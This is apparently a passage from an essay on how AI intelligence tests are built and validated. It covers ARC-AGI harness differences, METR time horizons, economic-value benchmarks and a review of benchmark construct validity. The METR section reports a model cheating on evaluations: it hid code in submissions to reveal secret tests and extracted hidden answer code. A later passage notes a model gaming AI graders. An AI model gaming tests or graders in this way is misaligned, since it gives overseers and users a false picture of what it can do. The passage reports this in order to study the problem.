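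The comparison with thermometers shows that this kind of circularity can be harmless, but not that it is harmless in intelligence tests. People came to trust thermometers because instruments built in different ways gave similar readings, and those readings fitted a theory that made new predictions. Intelligence tests would need similar evidence.

Part of this evidence is a pattern of agreement and disagreement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology to tests of AI models. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and they should differ from tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The simplest model that expresses both is the latent factor model, in which

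score = loading × ability + error

A test's loading on an ability measures how strongly the test reflects that ability. If scores and abilities all have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests of one ability is the product of their loadings. Two tests of mathematical reasoning with loadings of 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.64. If a spelling test has a loading of 0.8 on a different ability, and that ability has a correlation of 0.3 with mathematical reasoning, the spelling test's correlation with each mathematics test should be 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.19. If that correlation is also 0.64, all three tests may be measuring something more general, such as the size of the model, and the tester should stop describing two of them as tests of mathematics.

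Further evidence would come from correct predictions about outcomes that weren't used to choose the tasks, and from cases where a result forced people to change their minds. Many people once thought that playing chess well required intelligence, but that belief weakened greatly after Deep Blue. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, which is a reason to reject chess as a test regardless of who won. Without such a reason, a cynic could say that people reject every test as soon as a machine passes it.

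### Replacing tasks once machines solve them

The ARC-AGI tests are a useful case for this distinction between correcting a test and changing the standard because systems have met it. Chollet designed the first version in 2019 to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did badly for years, but an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent in December 2024, and by 2026 the best models were scoring about 98 per cent.

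ARC-AGI-2 (2025) used harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal, work out how the game behaves, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes the first two versions in its *Leaderboard* as measuring "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as challenging agents to adapt to new interactive environments.

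Here the concept of intelligence does seem to have led to a correction in the tasks. A system can solve a grid puzzle without choosing what to look at, and the C-Test had the same weakness. Most accounts of intelligent behaviour include finding information and forming goals, so there was reason to add them to the tasks regardless of how well machines were doing.

The choice of tasks still favours humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the series measures the gap between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize therefore adjusts the difficulty by testing people, and reports that humans can solve every environment. A tester who looks for tasks that people can do and machines can't should expect machines to score low at first. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, but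 that is weak evidence of how far behind machines were in general. The later rise is stronger evidence, since the scores come from environments that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

That rise was fast. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with one test set-up and 99.9 per cent with another. They differ in the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and sends its moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

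The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness adds 36 points over the first at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More effort helps a lot with the first harness but makes almost no difference with the second.

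If a tester reset a thermostat's running total every few minutes and let it keep only a short note, the thermostat would control the room's temperature much less well. Whether that would be a fair test depends on whether the total is part of the thermostat. The same question applies to Astra's memory, which ARC Prize's two harnesses treat differently. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same kind of memory. Results from the other harness are probably closer to what the model can do when its maker sets it up.

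Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is some evidence that it wasn't just trying moves at random, and learning the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is much of what the behavioural definition requires. OpenAI has since released newer versions of Astra, but the test can't measure much further improvement because one set-up already scores 99.9 per cent.

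### What counts as a success?

Testers who agree about the tasks and the harness may still disagree about which behaviours count as success. METR's measurements of AI models show how much this can matter.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human completion time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

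In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. For example, in one task Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

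| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A small invented example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

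| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls from 70 per cent on 4-hour tasks to 40 per cent on 16-hour tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then about 10 hours. If the tester excludes attempts that involved cheating, the model succeeds in four of seven 16-hour tasks and one of four 64-hour tasks. This puts the horizon at about 22 hours, though the estimate for the longest tasks rests on only four attempts. If cheating counts as success, the model still passes 70 per cent of the 64-hour tasks, so its horizon is longer than the longest tasks in the test. The model cheats most on long tasks, which determine the horizon.

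METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the rate of cheating depends partly on how testers word the prompts and task instructions, so some of the cheating may be due to the test.

A model that cheats isn't necessarily less intelligent. Finding a hidden answer can take more ingenuity than solving the task, and if the model's goal is a high score, cheating is a flexible and effective way to reach it. Under a literal reading of the behavioural definition, 270 hours might be the right figure. But METR wanted to know how well the model does the work that people give it, and finding a hidden answer doesn't show that. Deciding which goal to attribute to a system is an old problem, but here the tester's choice changes the result by a factor of more than twenty.

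Carmona's mice found their own ways of doing her tasks. An unexpected method deserves credit if it produces the outcome that the task stands for, as when a mouse finds food by a new route. Copying the answer to a programming task doesn't qualify, because it doesn't show that a model can program. Stating the outcome in advance helps to distinguish clever solutions from cheating, though people can't foresee every loophole. The problem persists in newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

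METR has since changed its tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

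The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. One was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' tests useful. Another was to rate philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. Both results depend on people's opinions about what is good, which is probably unavoidable with such tasks. A tester who accepts only answers that a computer can check will get more consistent scores but won't measure judgement.

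METR also chooses tasks by starting from a named outcome. In September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes it, and chose five tasks to help answer that question. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about concepts. Binet followed the same procedure for schools, and METR's version has the same gap. A model could do well at all five tasks and still not speed up the laboratory much, if the main delays came from work the tasks don't test.

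The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, while real work is messier. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that the length of task AI can complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly inside OpenAI from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. These are his own comparisons, and the companies may not divide work into tasks as METR does. Still, comparing test results with results at work is the right kind of check, and a large, growing discrepancy would be a good reason to revise the tasks.

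### Choosing tasks by value or by difficulty

Economic value is another outcome that testers can use to choose tasks. For GDPval (2025), OpenAI chose the sectors that contribute most to the American economy, then picked 44 well-paid occupations within them in which people mostly work at a computer. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which.

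The research firm SemiAnalysis wants to replace GDPval with a new test, GDPx, which it announced on 2 November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, explains that GDPval asks for single documents, whereas GDPx gives models up to eight hours in a realistic working environment. In the finance tasks, for example, a model has to find what it needs among thousands of files. GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. SemiAnalysis left out government, property and insurance because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues in the fields with the highest returns.

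Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. Every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in some fields, and that Astra would have come first if cybersecurity, biology and alignment were excluded. The ranking therefore depends on which fields count, much as the thermostat's score depended on the weight given to the room.

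These tests are useful to an employer, but a task's value is a poor guide to how much intelligence it requires. A task can pay well because few people hold the right licence, and a puzzle that needs a great deal of thought may be worth nothing. A task may also be of great value to one person and little value to another. In a message that Meystel and colleagues quote, the engineer Lawrence Fogel, whose son David wrote the Fogel definition discussed earlier, concluded from this that there can be no absolute measure of performance. He proposed measuring intelligence by the diversity of purposes a system can achieve in a range of environments, and including the cost.

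Another approach is to measure what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses eighteen scales for such things as reasoning, knowledge of various subjects and how unusual a question is. A language model followed written instructions to rate about 16,000 questions from existing tests on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then estimated the abilities of fifteen AI models from the levels of demand at which the models began to fail.

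Suppose two contracts are each worth $1,000 to a law firm. Drafting the first requires level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, and drafting the second requires level 2 knowledge and level 5 reasoning. The two tasks count equally in a test based on value. If a model can typically handle knowledge demands up to level 4 and reasoning demands up to level 3, we can predict from the scales that it will probably manage the first contract but not the second, because the second requires more reasoning than the model can usually handle.

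Researchers can use the scales to discover that a test measures something other than what its name suggests, for instance if a supposed reasoning test mostly requires knowledge. People still had to choose which eighteen demands to include, and these are human demands, so Millar could object on both counts. But predictions based on the scales can fail. Zhou and colleagues found that the scales helped to predict success on individual questions, including questions from tests left out when fitting the predictor. We wouldn't expect this if the list of demands merely reflected the researchers' assumptions.

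A tester could consider both a task's value, which is a reason to care about the result, and its demands, which help predict what the result implies about other tasks.

### How well do existing tests meet these standards?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model tests, or *benchmarks*, in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them using keywords and AI screening, and had 29 experts review the remaining papers.

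Of the papers, 78 per cent defined the concept their benchmark was meant to measure. But nearly half of these definitions were contested because the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

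Researchers often chose tasks for convenience. About 12 per cent of the benchmarks took all their questions from readily available sources, and another 27 per cent took some. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these problems therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

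The review left out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it missed some influential ones. When two reviewers independently read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers could presumably disagree about whether a definition is "contested", but the figure for statistical tests, which is one of the worst, leaves less room for interpretation.

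Bean and colleagues recommend much the same steps as the method at the start of this section: define the phenomenon, choose a representative sample of tasks, control for other abilities, study the errors and justify the result. They apply these steps to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The paper that introduced GSM8K names reading comprehension and logical reasoning as the sources of difficulty, and its model used a calculator so that arithmetic errors wouldn't obscure the reasoning. Bean and colleagues would also rate how much each problem depends on reading and how much on reasoning, as Zhou and colleagues do. Models do noticeably worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some of the original problems were in the training data. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but have more doubts about treating a high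 score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.
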